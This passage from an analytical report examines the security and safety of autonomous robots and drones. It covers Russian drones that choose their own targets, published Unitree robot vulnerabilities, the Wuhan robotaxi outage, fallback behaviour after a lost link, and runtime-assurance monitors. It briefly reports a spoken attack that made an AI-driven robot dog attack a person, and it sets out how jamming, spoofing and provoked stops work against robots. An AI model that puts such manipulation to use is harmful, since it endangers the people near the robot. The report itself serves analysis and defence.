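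HUR also described the V2U as searching for and selecting targets by itself. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, based on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us. These drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to run recognition software. They also flew in groups and coordinated using painted markings, which an opponent cannot jam but somebody could in principle copy.

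Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* interprets the hardware differently, judging that the V2U can probably fly by itself, follow satellite navigation or take directions from a pilot. The sources may be describing different versions, since Russia keeps changing the design.

A missing radio shows that nobody could have approved the target during the flight, but not that the drone chose it, because somebody could have entered the coordinates before launch. Better evidence comes from a different drone, the cheap Molniya. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that one hit a wall before reaching the station and that its debris killed three civilians.

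Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises The New York Times' investigation. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian specialists could examine the code, and they said it showed the kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They believe an operator sets a course for a place such as a petrol station, and the software picks the exact object to hit on arrival, perhaps a propane tank.

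A person therefore still chose the petrol station, and the machine made only the final choice. This helps explain how CSIS can call the V2U fully autonomous while saying, in its paper on definitions, that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, in which a drone receives a goal and works out everything else.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but not the one in the drone that killed the three people. The evidence that some Russian drones make the final choice of target without a person is still fairly strong, since the hardware and the code both support this. Much less is known about how well they choose, and nobody outside the Russian military can say how often a drone trained to recognise tanks attacks a bus.

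Such drones remain the exception. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning generally still needed some communication and an operator to guide them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reached a similar conclusion about American drones in August 2026. But developers in other countries are working on them too. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, and Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes a Swedish start-up's attack drone that picks and bombs targets with no human input or outside communication.

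### A large model far away or a small one on board

A drone that can recognise a tank may not detect that the tank's crew is surrendering. Such judgements need broader software, and the most capable AI models run in data centres. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, examines the choice between querying a large model over a link, which an enemy can jam or exploit, and carrying a smaller, less capable model on the drone.

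Memory is one obstacle. If each parameter (a learned number that helps determine a model's behaviour) takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. The Jetson Orin Nano, the type of computer in the Swedish drone, has 8 GB, enough for at most 16 billion parameters at this size, even if nothing else used the memory. A bigger computer would be heavier, cost more and drain the battery faster.

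Speed also matters. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer. That delay is acceptable when choosing which village to search, but too long for avoiding a tree. Neither small nor large AI models match a human pilot overall. GovAI finds that small models react quickly but cannot handle many complicated battlefield decisions, while large ones can reason about context but are too slow for many flying tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions.

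GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, if current trends in hardware and efficiency hold. Getting them to run quickly and reliably in combat may take longer. The best remote models will also have improved by then, so an army that wants drones to work without a link will still have to accept less capable models.

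In the meantime, GovAI expects armies to combine remote and onboard computing. It expects advanced autonomy to appear first in drones that use outside computers and in a small number of large, expensive aircraft, while small mass-produced drones carry simpler software. A drone might, for example, consult a remote model over friendly territory and rely on its own model near the target. One concern is that the drone would then be using its weaker model where a mistake could kill someone. GovAI expects armies to field less robust systems anyway, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are present, a condition that the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did not meet.

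### New ways in

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers: the sensors and motors, the operating software that connects them, the algorithms that make decisions, and the cloud services that supply data and updates. Attackers can start at any layer, and the effects spread to the others. If an attacker deceives a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, even planning software that works correctly may steer around a nonexistent obstacle or drive into a real one.

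Software misreads signs in different ways from human drivers, and an attacker can look for those mistakes in advance. Neupane and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a slight change to a speed limit sign, which most drivers would hardly have noticed, made Tesla cars speed up by 50 mph. The attack worked because the car was reading the sign instead of the driver, and it could be repeated on any car with the same camera system.

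Robots that understand speech can be vulnerable to spoken attacks. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports on a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 in which someone made an AI-driven robot dog attack a person just by talking to it. Filters that look for offensive or dangerous wording offer limited protection because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a polite instruction can produce a dangerous movement, depending on what is in front of the robot. For example, "Put the box down" is usually a harmless instruction, but it is dangerous if a child is sitting under the box.

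Cloud accounts let a problem in one machine spread to many. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes a researcher who found that the credentials inside one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to other people's vacuums in the same cloud region and, on some models, to open the camera and the stored map of the home. He tested this only on two vacuums he owned. Because the vacuums shared a cloud service, their maker, SharkNinja, was able to fix them all at once in July 2026 by changing that service, and owners didn't have to do anything.

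Update channels are also both necessary and risky. An attacker who can install software can change any of the robot's behaviour, including its safety limits. According to Neupane and colleagues, the Jeep was vulnerable because it lacked code signing, a check that new software comes from the maker. Independent robots tend to need updates more often than remote-controlled ones because their maps and learned models go out of date, so their makers can't simply close the channel.

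Finally, an enemy can learn a lot from a robot that carries everything it needs. A crashed drone under remote control contains radio equipment and perhaps some recorded video, whereas the crashed Molniya contained its unencrypted maps and target list. A defender who knows which objects a drone looks for can hide them or build decoys. Encryption would help, but a drone that must start up and work without contact must also carry the means to decrypt its own data. GovAI expects the leading AI companies to hesitate to put their best models on drones, because whoever recovers the wreck might copy the model.

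### Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese company that sells comparatively cheap robot dogs and humanoids, provides the best-documented series of security flaws in walking robots.

| Disclosed | Robots | Class of weakness | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Go1 dog | Remote-access service that owners did not know about | Location and live camera, and full control if the owner had kept the default password |
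| September 2025 | Go2 and B2 dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | Weak authentication and command injection in the wireless set-up | Full control, with possible spread to nearby robots |
| February 2026 | Go2 | Missing authentication | Full control that survives a restart |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU humanoid | Unsafe file handling; a separate route through Bluetooth and a missing ownership check in the cloud | Full control, including cameras and collision detection |
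| October 2026 | Go2 | Command injection | The ability to run commands on the robot's computer |

In command injection, software executes data from an outsider as if it were an instruction. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the public record of the September 2025 flaw, rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. It notes that all of Unitree's models use software descended from the same code, which is how one weakness could affect both dogs and humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), from the American government's vulnerability database, covers the February flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists the October flaw with a severity of 9.4 and no known use by attackers. The same class of weakness returned to the Go2 after a year, which suggests that Unitree was repairing individual faults without removing their cause.

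Unitree responded poorly at first. After the Go1 disclosure, it shut down the remote-access service but blamed hackers for illegally obtaining a management key and called such services common in the industry. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the problem, could not tell whether it was a deliberate backdoor or careless design. They reported the next flaw to Unitree in May 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company stopped answering in July, and the two researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

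Unitree's handling of security reports had improved by 2026. Olivier Laflamme, who found the G1 EDU flaws, reported them to the company privately before publishing them in August. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, which blocked the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, adds that the company paid a reward and that Laflamme described working with it as close to ideal. Fixing the robot itself took until 1 September, when Unitree released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

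Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another, but the demonstration involved only two robots in one room. How far an attack would spread through a warehouse is unknown. The G1 weighs about 40 kg, and an attacker could injure people by switching off the software that stops it from walking into them.

Surprisingly few of these problems come from the robots' independence. Wireless set-up, remote access and cloud accounts would create the same weaknesses in a robot that a person steered all the time. However, one of the G1 flaws was in its AI chatbot service, and the speech attack exploited the Go2's ability to act on what it hears. A robot can be autonomous and still heavily connected, in which case it gets little of the security that a drone gains from having no antenna.

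Unitree may not be worse than its competitors. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they can get and afford them. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database that gives a wider view. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it contains 255 flaws specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user, and the group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix, which is worrying for machines that stay in service for years. The database covers only flaws that researchers have looked for and published, so these counts don't measure how likely a given robot is to have one.

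### Noticing a compromised robot

Human supervision has one security advantage that on-board software can't easily replace. If a robot starts to behave strangely, somebody may notice and call it back or cut its power. A robot out of contact carries on until it finishes its task, breaks or runs out of energy.

The expected time a robot spends under an attacker's control is roughly *q* × *t*, where *q* is the chance that an attacker takes control during a mission and *t* is the time until somebody ends that control. If attackers succeed against a supervised robot on 5% of missions and its operator stops it after one minute, the average is 3 seconds per mission. An independent robot without a link might be compromised on only 1% of missions, but for 20 minutes each time, which averages 12 seconds. The independent robot is compromised one-fifth as often but spends four times as long under an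 attacker's control. The supervised robot loses its advantage if the operator takes more than four minutes to stop it.

That may well happen, because an operator usually monitors the robot through its own cameras and reports. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that one flaw lets an intruder join a session unnoticed alongside the operator, and another lets an intruder lock the operator out. INCIBE knew of no fix. Makris likewise warned IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide software in a Unitree robot to send out data and block new firmware without the user's knowledge.

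Supervision is therefore much more useful when it includes evidence from a source outside the robot, such as a ceiling camera or a person in the same corridor, and a stop switch that does not depend on the robot's main computer. An army usually cannot arrange this behind enemy lines. It could program the drone to turn back unless it receives a fresh authorisation every few minutes, but then the enemy could again defeat it with a jammer, by forcing it to retreat.

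Attacks also differ in scale and timing. A jammer affects only robots within its range, and only while it transmits, whereas a flaw in shared software is present in every robot that runs it, and the attacker can choose when to exploit it.

### A front-line drone and a hospital robot

One example of an independent robot is a drone that flies once, for half an hour, and chooses its final target by itself without any radio. Another is a hospital robot that carries medicines along corridors for years, finds its own way and stays on the hospital's network. Their independence affects an attacker's job roughly as follows, compared with versions that a person steers by radio.

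| Attack | Front-line drone | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Much harder, since it has no link | Harder, as it can keep driving, but such attacks are rare |
| Spoofing satellite navigation | Harder if it navigates by camera | No change, since it does not use satellites indoors |
| Hijacking its commands | Much harder in flight | Little change while it accepts commands over the network |
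| Deceiving its sensors or learned models | Easier, for example with decoys | Easier, especially if it obeys speech |
| Exploiting cloud accounts and updates | Possible before launch, but not in flight | Easier, with more software to maintain |
| Learning from a stolen or crashed machine | Easier, as it carries maps and target data | Easier, as it carries maps of the building |
| Keeping control without anyone noticing | Easier, because nobody can recall it | Little change if staff still watch it |

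Independence clearly makes the drone more secure. The enemy's most common weapon against it no longer works, and a half-hour flight leaves an intruder little time to find another. But much of the added risk falls on people near the target. If children walk up to the petrol station after launch, an operator with a working link might call off the attack, but a drone without an antenna can't receive that order.

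The hospital has far less to gain from independence. Its robot should be able to avoid people and find its way without the network, so that a Wi-Fi failure doesn't leave it blocking the door of an operating theatre, but there is little security reason to go further. The robot spends years within Bluetooth range of patients and visitors, and researchers will probably find new flaws in it in that time, so staff need to be able to see what it is doing, stop it and install fixes. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to keep them on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. That would close several routes into the hospital's robot too, but if the isolated network also cuts it off from the maker's cloud, somebody has to load each security update by hand.

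## When is stopping the safe choice?

A stop button helps only if a robot is less dangerous standing still than moving. That is nearly always true of a hospital robot but less often of a car in a fast lane, and a drone 100 metres up cannot safely switch off. Stopping also creates a security problem, because anyone who knows what makes a robot stop can stop it on purpose.

### Safe states

A safe state is one in which a machine poses no unreasonable risk. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that researchers and standards often used terms for fault tolerance without defining them. In their taxonomy, a fail-safe system stops performing its function after a fault and moves to a defined condition in which it stays safe. A fail-degraded system keeps working safely, but less well than usual. Outside the taxonomy,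 "fail-operational" describes any system that can keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced function. A lift that clamps itself to its rails when the cable breaks is fail-safe, while an airliner that keeps flying after losing an engine is fail-operational.

For a machine bolted to a factory floor, the safe state is usually to be switched off, because the machine then stays safe without energy, software or supervision. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a Siemens design as its reference, in which an emergency stop opens two contactors, heavy switches that cut the supply to the motors. The chain from button to contactors has a calculated rate of about seven dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running.

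Most moving machines cannot always stop safely. A drone with rotors falls when it loses power. A winged aircraft can glide, but only as far as its height allows, and it needs somewhere to land. A car that loses power rolls to a halt wherever it happens to be. These machines have to keep some functions working after a fault so that they can reach a place where it is safe to stop.

### A stopped car is not always a safe car

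An automated car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that "minimal" means the least risky state available at the time, which may still be riskier than anyone would accept.

Whether stopping is safe depends largely on the speed of the traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 106 metres from 100 km/h. Most drivers on a city street will notice a stationary car in time, but some will notice it too late on a motorway at night or just past a bend.

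A sudden stop can also be dangerous in town. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking this way could count as unsafe.

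Brettin and colleagues now propose allowing remote driving only where the car can reach an acceptable stop without the mobile network. Companies mostly go by the quality of that network, which nobody can guarantee. Suppose a remote driver is steering a robotaxi through roadworks that it can't handle itself. If the connection drops halfway, the driver can no longer steer and the car's own software is outside its operational design domain. Under the proposal, the remote driver may enter the roadworks only if a dedicated system on the car could stop it safely among the cones and workers.

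A stopped car also has to get moving again. EU rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found that the rules and the main standards give almost no detail on how to do this. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane could drive slowly to the hard shoulder, but the fault might make it swerve, or the operator might lose the connection on the way. Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptably risky, in which case the car arguably should not have been on that road. Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting automated driving to places where the car can stop at an acceptable risk. Applied strictly, this limit would probably exclude many tunnels, bridges and elevated roads.

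### A humanoid that must keep its balance

A walking humanoid that loses power falls over and can injure someone. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its motors, sensors and balancing software keep working. Established machinery standards, however, assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

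One stop function was built for a Unitree G1 EDU, the model whose security flaws Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. The robot carried one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded the open side. If anything broke a beam or anyone pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated industrial computer sent a stop command by radio. The robot had to come to a balanced standstill and stay there until an operator reset the system by hand. It had to do the same if the radio messages stopped arriving.

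Detecting a person and deciding to stop takes up to about 60 milliseconds. The radio message normally takes another 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the robot needs up to 20 to process it, but the robot then takes between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds. The robot treats the radio link as lost after 192 milliseconds. If the message took that long, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

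The standard ISO 13855 turns this time into a minimum distance between the light curtain and the danger:

S = K × T + C,

where K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total time to stop, and C allows for how far a person can reach through the beams before they react. With T at 1.1 seconds, K × T comes to 1.76 metres. That is more than the shorter side of the workspace, before adding C or the distance that the robot itself may walk towards the person. Nearly all of it comes from the robot's slow halt.

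A sharper halt would shorten the stopping distance but could knock the robot off balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so the stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride.

Ding and colleagues planned eight kinds of trial, including people breaking the beams while the robot walks or picks up a cube. Apart from timings, they have reported results for only one kind, the loss of the radio link. They cut the link three times in each of four ways, by switching off the access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the cable behind it and halting the industrial computer. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is a good start, but 12 trials are too few to show reliably how often the robot would fall. A robot that fell in one stop out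 of five would still have a 7% chance of staying upright 12 times in a row.

The safety argument covers only part of the system, so it is not a claim of certification for the whole. Engineers can assess the light curtain, the emergency stop and the industrial computer by established methods, up to the moment the stop command is sent. The argument excludes everything the robot does from receiving the command to standing still, because nobody has failure rates for its balancing software and its computer is ordinary commercial hardware. It also excludes an extra obstacle stop that uses the robot's own lidar.

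The study does not cover attackers. Jamming the radio would make the robot stop, as designed. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer, which the flaws Laflamme described made possible, could presumably make the robot ignore a stop command, because the command arrives through that computer.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped across the city of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, cited in Reuters'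 *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. He told Jiemian News that customer service did not answer his calls, and that after about half an hour a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Another passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), reached an employee within seconds of pressing the SOS button, was told that the network had failed, and got out. A woman named Zhou says in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* that passing traffic police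 rescued her and that she still paid the full fare.

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said they were still investigating. They reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. Baidu made no public statement at the time, and its customer service confirmed only that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city.

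The popular explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was presenting it as fact without a source. The messages that passengers heard also suggest lost contact, and Kröger and Brettin list loss of radio contact among nearly 30 reasons for such a stop. Lu said that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system responded, so that car at least could still drive. This explanation is plausible, but a bad software update could also stop many cars at once, and recorded messages and call-centre staff are poor evidence of the cause.

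On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings, but as of early December 2026 no finding on the cause appears to be public. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go still hadn't explained the failure, although some users had managed to order rides in outlying districts since August. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) quoted local officials as saying that the cars were doing road tests ahead of a phased return. China had also suspended new permits for such cars nationwide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), but authorisations were in force again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

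Whatever the cause, stopping in a fast lane was a poor fallback for any car that could still steer. Zhu said the cars should have pulled over. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, would require roughly that. 王 (2026) explains in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that a car that loses its connection or remote help would have to handle the situation safely by itself, for example by slowing down and pulling over.

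Restarting a fleet also takes time if a person has to check every car. At five minutes per car, ten operators would need 50 minutes to clear 100 cars, assuming the connection they need is working again.

### Stops that block emergency crews

Pulling over may not be safe if the vehicle stops in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles whose stops caused trouble. After a fatal shooting in Austin in March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the victims until someone at the scene steered it away by hand. During severe weather in the same city, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In Hollywood, a delivery robot held up a fire engine at a crossing.

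In 2023, nearly three years before the Wuhan stoppage, around ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. The cars apparently stopped because of a poor connection. Their operator, Cruise, blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

The cases come from news reports, hearings and city documents, and Tandon and colleagues call them a small sample. They cannot show how often stops obstruct emergency crews or how many crashes the same caution prevented. But they establish that judging a fallback only by whether it avoids collisions, as is usual, is too narrow. A stationary car rarely hits anybody, so the one in Austin did well by that standard, but it blocked an ambulance.

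Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise people in authority and follow their gestures and spoken instructions. They cite a system that identified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke or bad weather could make it less accurate. Even a system that read every gesture correctly would still have to determine whether the person waving is a police officer, the same problem the robotaxi had with its door.

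### A drone that loses its link

A drone that loses its control link can land at once, hover, fly home or carry on, and the best choice depends on why the link failed. If a delivery drone that navigates by satellite loses contact over a town, its radio may have broken, or somebody may be jamming it. Somebody may also be sending it a false position, which can lead it out of radio range and make the attack look like an ordinary loss of contact.

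| Response | Radio fault | Jamming of the control link | False navigation signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land at once | Safe only if the ground below is clear | The attacker chooses where it comes down and can take it | Limits how far it can go astray, but its map may be wrong about what is below |
| Hover | Gains time in case the link returns | The attacker can hold it there until the battery runs low | It drifts as the false position changes |
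| Fly home | Usually best | Usually good, unless the jammer is on the way home | Worst, because the attacker can steer it |
| Carry on | Acceptable on a short, clear route, but nobody can call it off | Defeats the jammer, at the same cost | It follows the wrong route, perhaps into a building |

The drone may be unable to tell jamming, spoofing and equipment faults apart. Strong radio noise suggests a jammer, but a receiver with a broken antenna may pick up nothing, and a careful spoofer imitates the strength of the real signals.

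Suppose, on some scale of harm, that landing at once costs 10 whatever the cause, while flying home costs 1 if the drone's position is genuine and 100 if it is false. If *s* is the chance that the position is false, flying home is better on average when

(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 100 < 10,

which means when *s* is below 1/11, or about 9%. A delivery company in a quiet town should therefore send its drones home, and an army facing skilled spoofers should not. But once opponents learn the rule, *s* changes. They have a reason to spoof drones that fly home and to jam drones that land.

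### Provoking a stop

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, without accessing the software or doing any damage. The cars responded to the cone by not driving, which is reasonable for a car with an unknown object in front of its sensors.

The harm depends on how long a stop lasts. If an attacker needs one minute to stop a car and walk to the next, and each car takes 20 minutes to restart, the attacker can keep about 20 cars out of action. Cutting the restart time to five minutes reduces that to about five cars.

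Attacks on shared equipment don't have this limit. A jammer can halt every robot within range if they all stop when they lose their link. If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost contact with the servers, an attacker who could break that connection might have been able to stop them too. Like Waymo's assistants in the San Francisco blackout, the operators would then face a fleet-wide failure, and they wouldn't know whether it was an accident or the start of an attack.

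### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to match the fallback to the problem. A car that loses its link but can still sense its surroundings and steer could finish the journey or park, so an attacker would gain much less by jamming the link. A car that loses a camera could slow down and leave the fast road, and one whose brakes are failing should stop as soon as it can. If hijacking is suspected, however, a separate device would have to stop the car, because the driving software may be under an intruder's control and should not choose where to park.

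Graded fallbacks need fail-operational hardware, which means spare power supplies, computers and sensors. A spare helps less when a single cause can disable both units. For safety calculations, Ding and colleagues use a cautious convention that 10% of failures have such a cause. If each power supply fails on 1 trip in 1,000, these shared failures alone would disable both on 1 trip in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if all failures were independent. Identical computers give even less protection against an attacker, because a flaw that lets an intruder into one also works on the other. Kröger and Brettin recommend parts of different designs, which cost more to buy, test and keep secure.

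A car that moves after a fault can also do harm. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. It should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane.

Cross-checks between sensors make it harder to provoke a stop with a false obstacle. The rule for combining their reports matters a good deal. Suppose each sensor independently reports a nonexistent obstacle 1 time in 1,000 and misses a real one equally often.

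| The car stops when | False stops | Missed obstacles | What an attacker gains by controlling one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Can stop the car at will |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 | Can hide an obstacle |
| Any two of three sensors report it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | Can raise either error to about 2 in 1,000 |

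Three sensors are clearly better, but they add cost, weight and computing time, and fog can impair several at once. A drone can do the equivalent by comparing its position from satellite navigation with camera images of the ground, as Russia's V2U does, but this works poorly over water or in the dark.

Letting people at the scene move a stopped car shortens each stop. Police in Austin have moved Waymo cars by hand. Tesla's remote badge check keeps out thieves but depends on a connection, which may have failed. A better compromise might be a control that lets anyone with a standard key move an empty car a short distance at walking pace. Thieves would eventually get copies of the key, but they couldn't take a car far with it. Emergency crews would still need training, and moving cars would take time away from the emergency.

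Finally, operators can limit how many cars stop in one place. Kröger and Brettin, who studied private cars, warn that a fleet may not find enough room on the hard shoulder. Cars cannot coordinate their stops by radio if the radio has failed, so the operator has to plan for them in advance. It could limit the number of cars on an elevated road to the number of places to pull over, and install new software on a few cars at a time so that one bad update cannot stop them all. However, staggering updates leaves the cars still waiting exposed to any security flaw the update fixes. A company that limits its cars on a busy road will also carry fewer passengers than a rival that takes the risk, so companies may not set such limits unless a regulator requires all of them to.

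## Can a simple trusted controller keep a complex one within safe limits?

Keeping a robot out of every place where it cannot stop safely makes it less useful. Runtime assurance is the main attempt to avoid that loss. The robot runs whatever complex software does the job best, and a simple trusted monitor overrides that software when the robot nears a safety limit. The monitor only has to detect when the limit is near, so it is much easier to prove correct than software that has to drive well.

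*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a trusted controller probably saved a life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Then the automatic system Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the complex controller in this case, and Auto GCAS did not have to detect why he had failed to recover.

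### The Simplex architecture

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts for a mobile robot. A complex controller does the normal work, and it may learn and adapt without any guarantees about its behavior. A simple backup controller can keep the robot stable and safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. A monitor checks the robot's state and the complex controller's commands, and selects which controller is connected to the motors.

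The complex controller proposes a command many times a second. The monitor calculates where each command would take the robot and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. If so, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, the backup takes over.

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at speed *v* = 4 metres per second. Its backup controller simply brakes, at *a* = 2 metres per second squared, and *t* = 0.5 seconds pass between the decision to brake and the moment the brakes bite. The monitor has to switch while the wall is at least this far away:

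*v*²/(2*a*) + *v* × *t* = 16/4 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 + 2 = 6 metres.

A robot 5 metres from the wall at this speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the robot in the smaller set of states from which the backup can still keep it safe, with some allowance for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to shrink the set by the most the robot's state can change in one time step. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot travels 0.4 metres between checks at constant speed, so the switch should come at 6.4 metres.

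The same formula shows how the monitor limits performance. At 8 metres per second the switching distance is 20 metres. If the robot's sensors can reliably detect a wall only 10 metres away, it cannot safely drive faster than about 5.4 metres per second, however good its driving software is.

The backup also has to hand control back eventually. If it does so as soon as the robot is out of danger, the complex controller may steer the robot straight at the wall again, and control switches back and forth between the two. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this "chatter" can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them, which prevents chatter but keeps the robot stopped for longer.

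The switching rule takes one line of algebra for a robot on a straight line, but for a drone in wind or an arm with seven joints, it is hard to calculate which states the backup can recover from. Engineers can map these states in advance, but this becomes impractical for complicated machines, and the map tends to be far too cautious. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at each step, as Auto GCAS does. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the whole design as dependent on a switching rule that is both safe and "performant".

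With this method, the work of proving the robot safe does not grow with the complexity of its main software, and engineers do not have to repeat it when that software changes. This is especially useful for a robot that gets a new learned model every month. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against using the method where a simple controller could do the whole job, because a monitor adds cost, attack surface and parts that can fail.

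### Safety filters and control barrier functions

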